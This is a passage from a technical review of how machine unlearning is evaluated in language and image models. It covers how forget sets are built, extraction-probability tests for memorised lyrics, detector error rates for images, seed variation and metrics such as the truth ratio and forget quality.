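| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Five known facts per author | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Five known and five unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

After unlearning with the smaller forget set, the known facts left out of it were barely less likely than facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting five facts about a person didn't make the model forget the person. Adding the unknown facts to the forget set barely helped the model forget the known ones and did a lot of extra damage to everything else.

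Kim and colleagues explain this through gradients. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set F moves the model's weights by η g(F), where g(F) is the direction that increases the error on F fastest and η is the step size. For any other set of questions D,

change in error on D ≈ η × g(F) · g(D)

If the two directions have little in common, their product is near zero and the step hardly affects D. This was roughly the case for known facts about the target authors and facts about other authors. The product was much larger for unknown facts. Since the model has no stored fact to erase, the step apparently disturbs its general ability to answer such questions instead. This experiment used only gradient ascent, which tends to do a lot of collateral damage, so gentler methods may do less harm.

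To avoid both errors, Kim and colleagues ask the model what it knows. Their method, CONFS, works as follows:

1. The model receives only the person's name and an instruction to recall everything about them. It does this five times.
2. GPT-4o breaks the resulting text into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Trump, university, Wharton School".
3. Where an object could have further details, the model gets a follow-up question. If it has named a book, for instance, CONFS asks when the book came out, and the model can reply "UNKNOWN".
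4. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question with a short answer.
5. The model answers each question five more times. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the original, and CONFS drops the fact if the average is 0.7 or higher.

The last step checks consistency rather than truth. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep a false claim if the model repeats it reliably, because users would hear it too. The threshold is rather lenient, since a fact can stay in the set even if three of the five new answers clearly contradict it.

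They then compared the result with the 400 question-answer pairs that the model had really learned about 20 TOFU authors. Precision is the share of the forget set that matches something the model learned. Recall is the share of what the model learned that the forget set covers. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model has learned ten facts about an author, and four of the eight questions in a forget set each cover a different one of those facts. Precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/10 = 0.40, and F1 is 0.44. If someone adds twelve questions about things the model never learned, recall stays at 0.40, but precision falls to 4/20 = 0.20 and F1 to 0.27. Low recall corresponds to Under Unlearning, and low precision to Out-of-Knowledge Unlearning.

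| Forget set | Pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a language model | 392 | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.123 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 0.258 | 0.158 | 0.195 |
| CONFS before the consistency check | 757 | 0.227 | 0.375 | 0.283 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.430 | 0.378 | 0.402 |

The set from RWKU's procedure has 4,000 pairs, ten times as many as the list of known pairs, but it covers only 16% of the known pairs, or about 63. Judging by its precision, about 1,030 of its pairs match something the model learned, so the set must repeat the same few facts many times. Its questions also tend to be vague, such as a request to summarise an author's writing style.

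CONFS does better, but over half of its questions still match nothing on the list. Its recall of 0.378 is probably an underestimate, because GPT-4o, which judged the matches, required a single pair to cover a whole answer from the list. In more than half of the misses, CONFS had found at least part of the answer.

Unlearning on TOFU improved when the forget set matched the model's knowledge more closely. After gradient ascent with the CONFS set, the ROUGE-L score was 0.37 for the target authors and 0.85 for the others. With RWKU's procedure, it was 0.59 for the targets and 0.38 for the others, so the model had lost more of what it should have kept. Surprisingly, CONFS also did better than the full list of known pairs, which gave 0.54 and 0.57. The size and wording of a forget set therefore probably matter as well as its facts.

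On ten real people from RWKU, the gain nearly disappeared. After gradient ascent, the score on ordinary questions was 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's own forget sets. After NPO, it was 0.080 with either.

### How the form of a question changes the result

RWKU has questions about the same people in three forms. The table gives Kim and colleagues' ROUGE-L scores for the first ten people when they used RWKU's own forget sets. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse with a reply such as "I don't know".

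| Model | Fill in the blank | Ordinary question | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.615 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.104 |
| After NPO | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.147 |
| After rejection tuning | 0.454 | 0.525 | 0.576 |

Gradient ascent looks better than NPO on ordinary questions and adversarial prompts, but worse on fill-in-the-blank items. The differences are small and come from only ten people, so the ranking could easily change with another ten.

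Free answers can also hide knowledge that the model still has. On TOFU, rejection tuning with the full list of known pairs mostly taught the model to refuse. Its ROUGE-L score for the target authors fell from 0.98 to 0.02, but it still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.67. Xu and colleagues likewise warn in their survey that refusal alone does not establish removal.

A multiple-choice test might well have caught this, since the model only has to prefer the right option to the wrong ones. But multiple choice can overstate what the model knows, because it gives credit for guesses and elimination. A score near 25% on WMDP shows only that the model no longer picks the right option more often than chance. Someone who wants to misuse the model would ask for an explanation, and the test doesn't include such requests.

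Paraphrases are another problem for TOFU, because its question-answer pairs have fixed wordings. Xu and colleagues warn that a synonym or a different word order can bring back a fact that the model seemed to have forgotten. BiForget therefore has the model rewrite each statement in other styles and adds the new versions to the forget set. On TOFU's smallest split, this raised the forget-quality score from 0.08 to 0.92 for OBLIVIATE, an unlearning method by some of the same researchers. The gains were much smaller for NPO (0.27 to 0.33) and RMU (0.77 to 0.79). These scores come from TOFU's own questions, so they are only indirect evidence about paraphrases.

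The result also depends on whether the test treats an answer as running text or as separate facts. One of TOFU's answers is "The author's full name is Rajeev Majumdar and he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh." If an unlearned model writes the same sentence but ends it with "Paris, France", it reproduces 12 of the 14 words (86%) but gets both the city and the country wrong. Separate questions about the name, the city and the country would show which facts remain.

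But splitting up sentences can introduce new errors. The matching CONFS question asks in which city Majumdar "is located", with Dhaka as the answer. That is a different claim from where he was born, since he may have moved.

### Questions the model should still answer

A language model that can't answer anything passes every test of forgetting. When Xu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the Harry Potter novels, the model scored zero both for reciting passages and for answering questions about them. It also scored zero on the abilities it was supposed to keep, compared with 74.5 for the retrained reference. After rejection tuning on TOFU, the model refused questions about the target authors, but it also scored 0.02 on the other invented authors, on real authors and on world facts.

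Questions about unrelated subjects catch failures like these, but they can miss damage close to the target. Zhu and colleagues also built a biosecurity forget set by having GPT-4o-mini pick relevant documents from two large text collections. They used it on Llama 3 with representation rerouting, a method that redirects the model's internal activations on the forget set. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell to 26.8%, the lowest for any of the four forget sets they tried with this method, while the score on general trivia rose slightly. But the model had lost most of its knowledge of biology, including much that a student would need. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 29.4% on college biology and from 63.0% to 27.6% on college medicine.

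ConceptGuard pairs each harmful question with a harmless one that is as similar as possible. Its 2,583 pairs cover 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. One pair contains a request for a script that steals user data and a question about how to protect user data on a network.

Kale and Harris started from a public collection of harmful prompts and answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled the concept in each prompt, and two graduate students merged narrow concepts into broader ones. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless query and answer for each harmful example. The harmful answers make up the forget set and the harmless ones the retain set. GPT-5 also wrote a test question for every answer in both sets.

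Kale and Harris first fine-tuned four models on both sets, so they knew what the models had learned, and then tried to remove the harmful half. GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, both from 0 to 1. The main measure is

contextual separation = helpfulness − harmfulness

The table gives all three scores for Qwen-2.5-3B and the separation for Llama-3.1-8B.

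| Model | Harmfulness (Qwen) | Helpfulness (Qwen) | Separation (Qwen) | Separation (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| After SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| After RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| After UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
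| Fine-tuned on harmless answers and refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

If harmful questions were the only test, gradient ascent would be the best unlearning method for Qwen. It gives a slightly lower harmfulness score than that of the model that never saw the harmful answers, but it leaves Qwen nearly useless on harmless questions. SimNPO and RMU preserve much more usefulness, though on both models they reach at most about half the separation of the reference.

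The form of the prompt can also change which unlearning method appears to remove more. When Kale and Harris gave the Qwen model the beginning of a harmful answer to continue, RMU left less of the original text than SimNPO (0.13 against 0.16 by ROUGE-L). When they asked a question instead, SimNPO left less (0.14 against 0.22).

Readers need to see helpfulness and harmfulness as well as contextual separation. A model with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a harmfulness of 0.5 gets the same contextual separation as one with 0.5 and 0.1, although the first is far more dangerous. The harmful and harmless examples in each pair also differ more than they need to. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could learn to separate them partly by style, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. Many of the harmless questions are about defending against an attack, which may require different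 knowledge from carrying it out.

Jeung and colleagues test the separation in another way, by putting two TOFU questions in the same prompt. One concerns an author the model should have forgotten, and the other an author it should remember. They use both orders and calculate

separability = average score on the retain questions − average score on the forget questions

with negative results counted as zero. The scores combine word overlap, similarity in meaning and the verdict of a language model. A model that answers both questions scores near zero, and so does a model that answers neither.

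Methods that did well on single questions did badly on this test. One trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. On TOFU's smallest split, it scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for keeping other knowledge, but only 0.04 for separability. When a prompt included a question about a forgotten author, the model also stopped answering the other question properly.

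Models trained to say "I don't know" failed differently. They often refused the second question in a prompt even when both questions were about authors they should remember. When both were about authors they should have forgotten, they answered the first correctly more often than when it was asked alone. The best of these older methods reached a separability of 0.28.

Jeung and colleagues then trained models on prompts that mix the two kinds of question, in both orders. This raised separability to 0.55 for a version that outputs "I don't know". The improvement also held in prompts with up to eight questions, where most other methods either answered every question or refused them all. But the test prompts have much the same format as the training prompts, and the 0.55 was measured on a split with only two authors to forget.

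## Finding the text to forget in a large corpus

A developer can build a forget set by prompting the model for what it has learned, as Kim and colleagues did. But if a songwriter wants a model to stop reproducing a song's lyrics, the developer may prefer to search the training data for the text the model learned them from.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested several ways of doing this search. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. After unlearning, the model should no longer recite the requested works, but it should still recite the others and answer factual questions about all of them. Few companies want a model to recite other people's songs, but this requirement checks that the removal affects only the requested works.

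### Where the words of a song turn up

Jha and colleagues searched Dolmino, a collection of text for the later stages of training the Olmo 3 models, for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matches in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the sources included a Python file on GitHub, a Baltimore Sun report on a flash mob, and a food review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Exact matches of five or more consecutive words cover 94.2% of the song, and matches of 25 or more cover 56.4%. The five-word figure is weak evidence, because any large corpus contains many ordinary five-word phrases, but a 25-word match almost certainly comes from the lyrics.

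Some text that matches a song's lyrics comes from an older source. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after Dolmino's cutoff of December 2024, but matches of seven or more words cover about 20% of its lyrics because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set built from these matches would include the poem, which nobody asked to remove.

Exact search also misses near-copies of the text to be forgotten. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of them. For the passages they examined, they found near-copies that the filter had missed. When they deleted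 any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and much of the remainder was simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model retrained without the forget set can therefore still reproduce the text if the forget set contains only exact copies.

### Measuring whether a model can recite a passage

CleanSlate gives the model 100 characters of a work and calculates the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. Models generate text token by token, so this is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, each given everything before it:

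p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single pass through the model gives all of these probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to generate any text. Each 200-character window counts as extractable if p is at least 0.001.

In English, 100 characters are roughly 25 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, then p = 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.0038, and the window is extractable. At 0.7 per token, p is about 0.00013, and the window is not extractable. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of measure and also shows how to convert p into a number of attempts. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so at 0.8 per token a user would need 184 attempts for an even chance.

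The windows start every 10 characters, so a song of 1,200 characters has 101 of them. The song is eligible for a request if at least 5% of its windows, in this case six, are extractable. The continuations in six neighbouring windows span only 150 characters, so part of a chorus can be enough to make a whole song eligible. Jha and colleagues ran this check separately on each original model, much as a tester of image generators looks for triggering prompts. Only 38 works qualified for the smallest model, Olmo-3-7B.

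The threshold comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which used it for continuations of 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues checked it on books published after the models' training and found nothing extractable except copyright notices and popular quotations. But a probability of 0.001 requires an average of about 87% per token over 50 tokens and only about 76% over 25, so CleanSlate's version is more lenient and probably has some false positives. Jha and colleagues found high probabilities for parts of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, in two models that are older than the song. The chorus is so repetitive that a model can continue it without having seen it.

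### Four ways to choose the text

Jha and colleagues compared three search methods and a stress test:

- BM25 on pretraining text. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It searched about 11% of Dolma 3, the main training collection for Olmo 3, and kept the 100 best segments for each work.
- BM25 on Dolmino, with the same procedure.
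- Infini-gram on Dolmino. This tool finds the longest exact matches with the requested text, starting from 20 characters. The method keeps the 100 longest and takes the text around them.
- The stress test, which skips the search and uses every window of the requested works as the forget set. These are the same windows that later test the model.

All four methods produce pairs, each made up of 100 characters of text and the 100 that follow, and the three search methods are limited to 128 pairs per work. Dolma 3 and Dolmino are training data for the Olmo models. For the other models in the study, they are only a stand-in for the actual training data.

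### The same text under three unlearning methods

The table gives the reduction in the number of extractable windows, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. "Requested" means the works the model should stop reciting, and "other" means the rest of the benchmark, where the ideal reduction is zero.

| Forget set | SimNPO, requested | SimNPO, other | UNDIAL, requested | UNDIAL, other | RMU, requested | RMU, other |
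|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 10.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| BM25, Dolmino | 6.8% | 20.1% | 92.9% | 86.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| Infini-gram, Dolmino | 7.9% | 20.6% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 34.8% | 44.3% |
| Stress test | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 84.1% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

The unlearning method matters far more here than the search method. With the same text from the first search, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested windows, RMU removed 32.8% and UNDIAL removed 98.2%. In the conference abstract of *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and colleagues write that retrieved forget sets often lead to weak suppression, which is true of SimNPO but clearly not of UNDIAL.

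SimNPO's weak result is surprising because the method ranked first of eight in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a comparison on benchmarks that supply the forget set. Jha and colleagues gave SimNPO one pass through the forget set and weighted the forgetting loss at an eighth of the retain loss, while UNDIAL and RMU had two passes and equal weights. The gap between 10.5% and 98.2% may partly reflect SimNPO's milder settings.

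RMU removed an average of 32.8% of the requested windows, but its results varied widely across the three models. It removed 97.0% from Llama and 1.6% from Qwen, while the number in Olmo rose very slightly. It also cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 50.6% to 1.9%.

UNDIAL removed 98.2% of the extractable windows from the requested works, but it also removed 83.5% from the other works, so only about 15 points of the 98.2% seem to come from having found the right text. This calculation is rough because the requested works all started with many extractable windows, whereas many of the other works had only a few, which were probably closer to the threshold. A slight general drop in probability could push many of those windows below 0.001. That might also be why SimNPO, with the first forget set, removed 51.2% of the other windows from Llama but only 28.9% of the requested ones.

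Other works fared no better in the stress test. SimNPO removed an average of 99.4% of the requested windows across the study's six models, but also 86.3% of the windows that should have stayed. Jha and colleagues suspect that songs depend on overlapping text in the training data. I think the retain set is also a likely cause, though the study doesn't test this. It consisted of 1,646 passages from Wikipedia articles and no lyrics, so nothing in training required the model to keep reciting other songs.

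The damage to general abilities also depended on the unlearning method. On the three models in the table, the stress test lowered the average score on six ability tests by 5.1 points with SimNPO and left it almost unchanged with UNDIAL.

### One sample of works, and forget sets of different sizes

Jha and colleagues drew 50 works for each model and reused them for every forget set. This makes comparisons between search methods on one model fair, since the works were the same for every method. But they report no second draw, so the size of the differences between methods could depend on which works were drawn, and random forget sets are known to give varying results.

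The closest thing to a second draw was a test with 100 works on Llama and Qwen. On Llama, Infini-gram with SimNPO removed 49.0% of the requested windows, compared with 19.4% for 50 works. In the stress test with SimNPO, Llama's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 points after unlearning 50 works, but by only 2.4 points after unlearning 100, although one would expect more unlearning to do at least as much damage. The cause could be the particular works or chance in the training, and only repeated runs could distinguish between them.

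Comparisons between models are even weaker, because each model has its own sample. Jha and colleagues observe that the retrieved sets worked better on the larger models, but the sample for Olmo-3-32B has 67,323 windows and the sample for Llama has 8,513, so the works in the Olmo sample must be much longer in total.

The forget sets also differ in size. For Llama, the first BM25 search produced 2,901 pairs, the two Dolmino searches about 6,000 each, and the stress test 8,513. Each unlearning method used a fixed number of passes, so a larger set meant more training. The stress test therefore gave Llama nearly three times as much training as the first search, as well as different text.

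Training length could matter a lot when comparing forget sets. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) used *WMDP*'s biosecurity documents as the forget set and found that RMU worked almost as well with a random 5% of them as with the full set, provided that training went on for longer. Size can't explain all of the differences between forget sets in CleanSlate, though. With SimNPO on Llama, the first BM25 set removed 28.9% of the requested windows and the Dolmino set removed 16.7%, although the BM25 set was less than half as large. A fairer comparison would give every forget set the same number of training steps.

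### Reciting a work and knowing about it

CleanSlate mainly measures exact recitation, which is much narrower than knowledge of a concept. To test knowledge separately, Jha and colleagues had a language model write 12,088 factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. After unlearning with UNDIAL on the stress test's forget set, Llama had no extractable windows left in the requested works, but its accuracy on these questions had fallen only from 25.6% to 22.8%. That is roughly the desired result for a copyright request, but it would be a failure if the request were to forget Harry Potter.

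Even as a test of recitation, the measure can miss cases. It doesn't count a continuation with one wrong word, although a publisher might well object to it. When Cooper and colleagues increased the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens, they could extract more passages from books in the training data. A window that passes CleanSlate's test after unlearning might therefore fail with a longer prompt.

### A control with random text

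CleanSlate has no control in which the forget set is random text of the same size. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) includes one, but for a different kind of request, in which a contributor wants their own writing removed. OriginBlame is a tool that records who wrote each piece of training data as developers process it. The developer can then look up a contributor's records instead of searching for similar text, but only if the tool was in use from the start.

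Xue fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions and answers from 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages. For each of three contributors, Xue compared a forget set of the contributor's records with a random set of the same size. Xue measured damage by the model's perplexity on the remaining text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Unlearning with NPO raised perplexity from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 for the contributors' records, and to 7.4 or 7.5 for the random sets.

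Xue concludes that knowing the source reduces collateral damage when the forgetting is similarly strong. But it is doubtful that the forgetting was similarly strong, because after NPO the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers in the contributors' sets from partial prompts, compared with 5% to 45% for the random sets. The contributors' sets may have done less damage because the model forgot less. Xue also ran each condition only once, with one random set per contributor. The advantage didn't appear with RMU, which barely made the model forget anything.

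## Deciding whether an output still shows the concept

CleanSlate's recitation test needs no judge, because the tester can use the model's own token probabilities to calculate the extraction probability of an exact passage. Most other tests need a judge to decide, for example, whether a picture is in Van Gogh's style or whether an answer gives away a fact. With 10,000 test prompts, the judge is usually another model, and its mistakes become part of the residual rate.

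### Automatic judges for images

Testers of image generators use several kinds of detector:

- Trained classifiers learn a fixed set of categories from labelled images. ResNet-50, trained on the photo collection ImageNet, recognises objects such as churches and parachutes. A common style classifier learned its painters from WikiArt.
- Nudity detectors include NudeNet, which searches an image for exposed body parts, and Q16, which labels whole images as safe or harmful and treats nudity as one kind of harm.
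- CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into vectors, so that an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two. CLIP accuracy instead checks which of two captions, such as "nude" and "properly dressed", lies closer to the image.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of images without the concept that it flags. Many detectors produce a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases sensitivity but also increases the false-positive rate.

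### How often the detectors are wrong

In their 2025 study of image unlearning, Liu and colleagues tested the usual detectors on four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Their images came from the detectors' own data collections, from the web images used to train Stable Diffusion, and from Stable Diffusion itself. The table covers only the last group, which is closest to what a detector has to judge in an unlearning test. Liu and colleagues published accuracy and sensitivity, and half of the images in each test set were targets, so

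false-positive rate = 1 + sensitivity − 2 × accuracy

| Target | Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Nudity | Q16 | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Nudity | CLIP accuracy | 99.4% | 43.6% |
| Nudity | Liu and colleagues' classifier | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | CLIP accuracy | 78.8% | 4.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | Liu and colleagues' classifier | 99.0% | 1.5% |
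| Churches | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Churches | Liu and colleagues' classifier | 99.4% | 1.2% |
| Parachutes | ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 0.1% |
| Parachutes | Liu and colleagues' classifier | 96.7% | 1.2% |

NudeNet missed 43% of the nude images but rarely flagged one without nudity. Q16 missed 94% of the nude images. CLIP accuracy, by contrast, flagged 44% of the images without nudity. Two papers could therefore report very different residual rates for the same unlearned model and prompts if they used different detectors.

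CLIP accuracy did much better on objects, with at least 98.5% of the generated images classified correctly for both churches and parachutes. The CLIP score was less useful. When Liu and colleagues compared images from prompts with and without the target words for nudity and Van Gogh's style, the scores overlapped too much to separate the two groups reliably. The WikiArt style classifier worked well on WikiArt but missed many Van Gogh images from the web and from Stable Diffusion.

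Liu and colleagues built their own classifier by adding a small trained layer for each target on top of CLIP's image model. It is clearly the best in the table, but its training images came from the same sources as the test images, which gave it an advantage. It did worse on NudeNet's own collection, where it flagged 13.5% of the images without nudity. The labels are also uncertain, because the generated "target" images came from prompts that asked for the target, and some may not show it. If so, the older detectors are better than they look here. Using the classifier for a fifth target would require new labelled images and more training.

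### Correcting a rate for detector errors

If a tester knows a detector's error rates, the observed rate can be corrected. Let t be the true share of images that show the concept, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The detector flags a share s of the images with the concept and a share f of the rest:

observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

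Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives flags 6% of an unlearned model's images. Then

true rate = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. In 1,000 images, about 12 show the concept. The detector flags 11 of those and 49 of the other 988, so most of the reported 6% is false alarms. When so little of the concept remains, a small error in the false-positive rate matters a great deal. At 4% the estimate would be 2.3%, and at 6% it would be zero.

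A detector that misses many images of the concept instead makes it look rarer than it is. With the error rates in the table, if NudeNet flags 6% of the images, about 10% actually show nudity, and if Q16 flags 3%, about 45% do.

Comparing the unlearned model with the original, as the earlier section on image prompts recommends, removes part of this problem. If false positives are rare and the detector misses the same share of each model's images of the concept, dividing one model's detection rate by the other's cancels out the effect of the misses. But the shares may well differ, because unlearning can change how the concept looks.

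### When unlearning distorts the images

Suppose the tester measured the detector's 90% sensitivity on the original model's images, but the unlearned model draws the concept in a smeared or cartoonish way that people still recognise. The detector will then miss more than 10% of the images that show the concept. In the table, the observed rate stays at 6% and the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Sensitivity on the unlearned model's images | True rate |
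|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 20.0% |

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe what may be a case of this kind in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They used Liu and colleagues' classifiers to test unlearning on SDXL-Turbo, an image generator that needs only one to four steps per image. With four steps, the classifier detected a parachute in 98.0% of the original model's images but only 17.2% after ESD. CLIP still detected one in 67.6% of the images after ESD, which Xiahou and colleagues found to be dense, abstract and cartoonish.

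Before any unlearning, the classifier found no Van Gogh style in 57.7% of the pictures SDXL-Turbo generated with one step per image. The model may often fail to paint the style in a single step, or the classifier may fail to recognise it. After ESD, the figure was 59.0%, which would look like a partial success without the original model's score for comparison.

Sometimes an output no longer shows the concept but has lost the rest of the picture too. Xiahou and colleagues compared five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAEUron, which suppresses selected internal features during generation, had the highest average forgetting score, at 97.4%. But its FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ (lower is better), was 267, compared with 65 to 87 for the other four. Liu and colleagues found that after Receler was used to remove nudity, up to 38.6% of the images contained no person.

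The safest remedy is to have people label a sample of the unlearned model's images, including some that the detector passed, and use those labels to estimate both of the detector's error rates. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, had people judge 2,000 images for each of ten methods and reported that the verdicts closely matched the detector's. That is reassuring for nudity, but people may agree less with a detector about painting styles. They also used one detector during unlearning (NudeNet) and another for testing (Open-NSFW2), because a model trained against a detector can learn to fool it without forgetting the concept.

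### One prompt, many images

A number called the seed determines the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The same prompt with a different seed produces a different picture. Benchmarks often fix one seed per prompt so that others can reproduce the result.

To find out what this hides, Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts for nudity and generated one image from each with the benchmark's fixed seed. They also generated 20 images from each prompt with different seeds, or 4,000 per method. An image counted as a failure if Open-NSFW2 gave it a nudity score above 0.5. The last column of the table shows how often nudity appeared with other seeds, counting only prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. FMN, the only new method here, weakens the model's attention to the target's name.

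| Model | Failures, one seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures on prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| After FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| After UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| After MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| After Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| After ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| After SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call the fixed-seed result a "safety illusion". I think this is only partly right. The first two columns are close for most methods, so one image per prompt gave a fair estimate of the average residual rate, but it couldn't show which prompts were safe. After UCE, 129 of the 200 prompts passed, but a quarter of the further images from those prompts showed nudity. For the 71 that failed, the published figures imply a rate of roughly one half, so the two groups did differ, but much less than the labels "pass"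 and "fail" suggest.

Any claim about an individual prompt requires several images from that prompt. If a prompt produces the concept 7% of the time, it will pass a one-image test 93% of the time, but a user who generates 20 images from it has a 77% chance of seeing the concept at least once.

Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that the unlearning itself is part of the cause. Most methods draw starting noise at random during training, so many training steps use noise that wouldn't have produced the concept anyway. Their alternative generates images from 20 candidate noises, scores them with a detector, and trains on the four that show the concept most strongly. Adding it to ESD reduced failures from 510 to 201 out of 4,000.

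### Scoring written answers

Every way of scoring a language model's answers has a weakness. As the section on questions showed, multiple-choice accuracy gives credit for guesses, text overlap such as ROUGE can be high when the facts are wrong, and a refusal can hide knowledge that the answer's probability still reveals. Exact-match accuracy also misses correct answers that are worded differently, as Xu and colleagues point out in their survey. Similarly, the probability of the reference answer falls if the model merely prefers a different wording.

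*OpenUnlearning* (2025) directly tests such measures, though not the refusal rate. Its developers trained 30 small language models on facts about all of TOFU's invented authors, and 30 others without the facts about a tenth of those authors. To make the test harder, they presented the facts in different forms, such as paraphrases and biographies, and gave some models in the second group wrong answers in place of the missing facts. A good measure should score the models with the knowledge higher than those without it. The first column of the table gives the probability that a measure does this for a random pair of models, one from each group, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

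The other two columns, where 1 is the best score, cover unlearned models that seemed to have forgotten. One shows whether the measure stayed low after compression to 4-bit weights, which adds no knowledge. The other shows whether the model relearned the facts no faster than a model that had never seen them.

| Measure | Detects knowledge | Compression | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
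| Membership inference (from the model's loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength, which had the best overall score, depends on how much of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. ROUGE and raw probability were noticeably worse at detecting knowledge. These results come from one benchmark and one model with about a billion parameters, so the ranking could differ for a large model and facts about real people.

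### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a wrong answer in a similar form. The correct one is a paraphrase, so the model gets no credit for remembering the original wording. *OpenUnlearning* uses the version

truth ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.75. If they are equal, it is 0.5. According to *OpenUnlearning*, TOFU's version is the smaller of p(correct)/p(wrong) and p(wrong)/p(correct). That gives 0.33 in this example and 1 when the probabilities are equal.

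Even a model that never saw the facts may assign some answers a higher probability than others, so a tester can't tell from an average truth ratio alone what the right value would be. Forget quality therefore compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. The tester calculates each model's truth ratio for every question in the forget set, then compares the two groups of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

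The test uses the largest gap, D, between the two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 50% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.6 but only 40% of the reference's do, the gap at that point is 0.10. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both collections came from the same distribution. A value near 1 counts as good forgetting, and a value below 0.05 would normally count as a detectable difference. With n questions,

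p ≈ 2 × (e^(−nD²) − e^(−4nD²) + e^(−9nD²) − …)

The number of questions appears in every term, so the same gap gives very different scores on TOFU's three splits.

| Questions in the forget set | Forget quality when D = 0.10 | D at which forget quality falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
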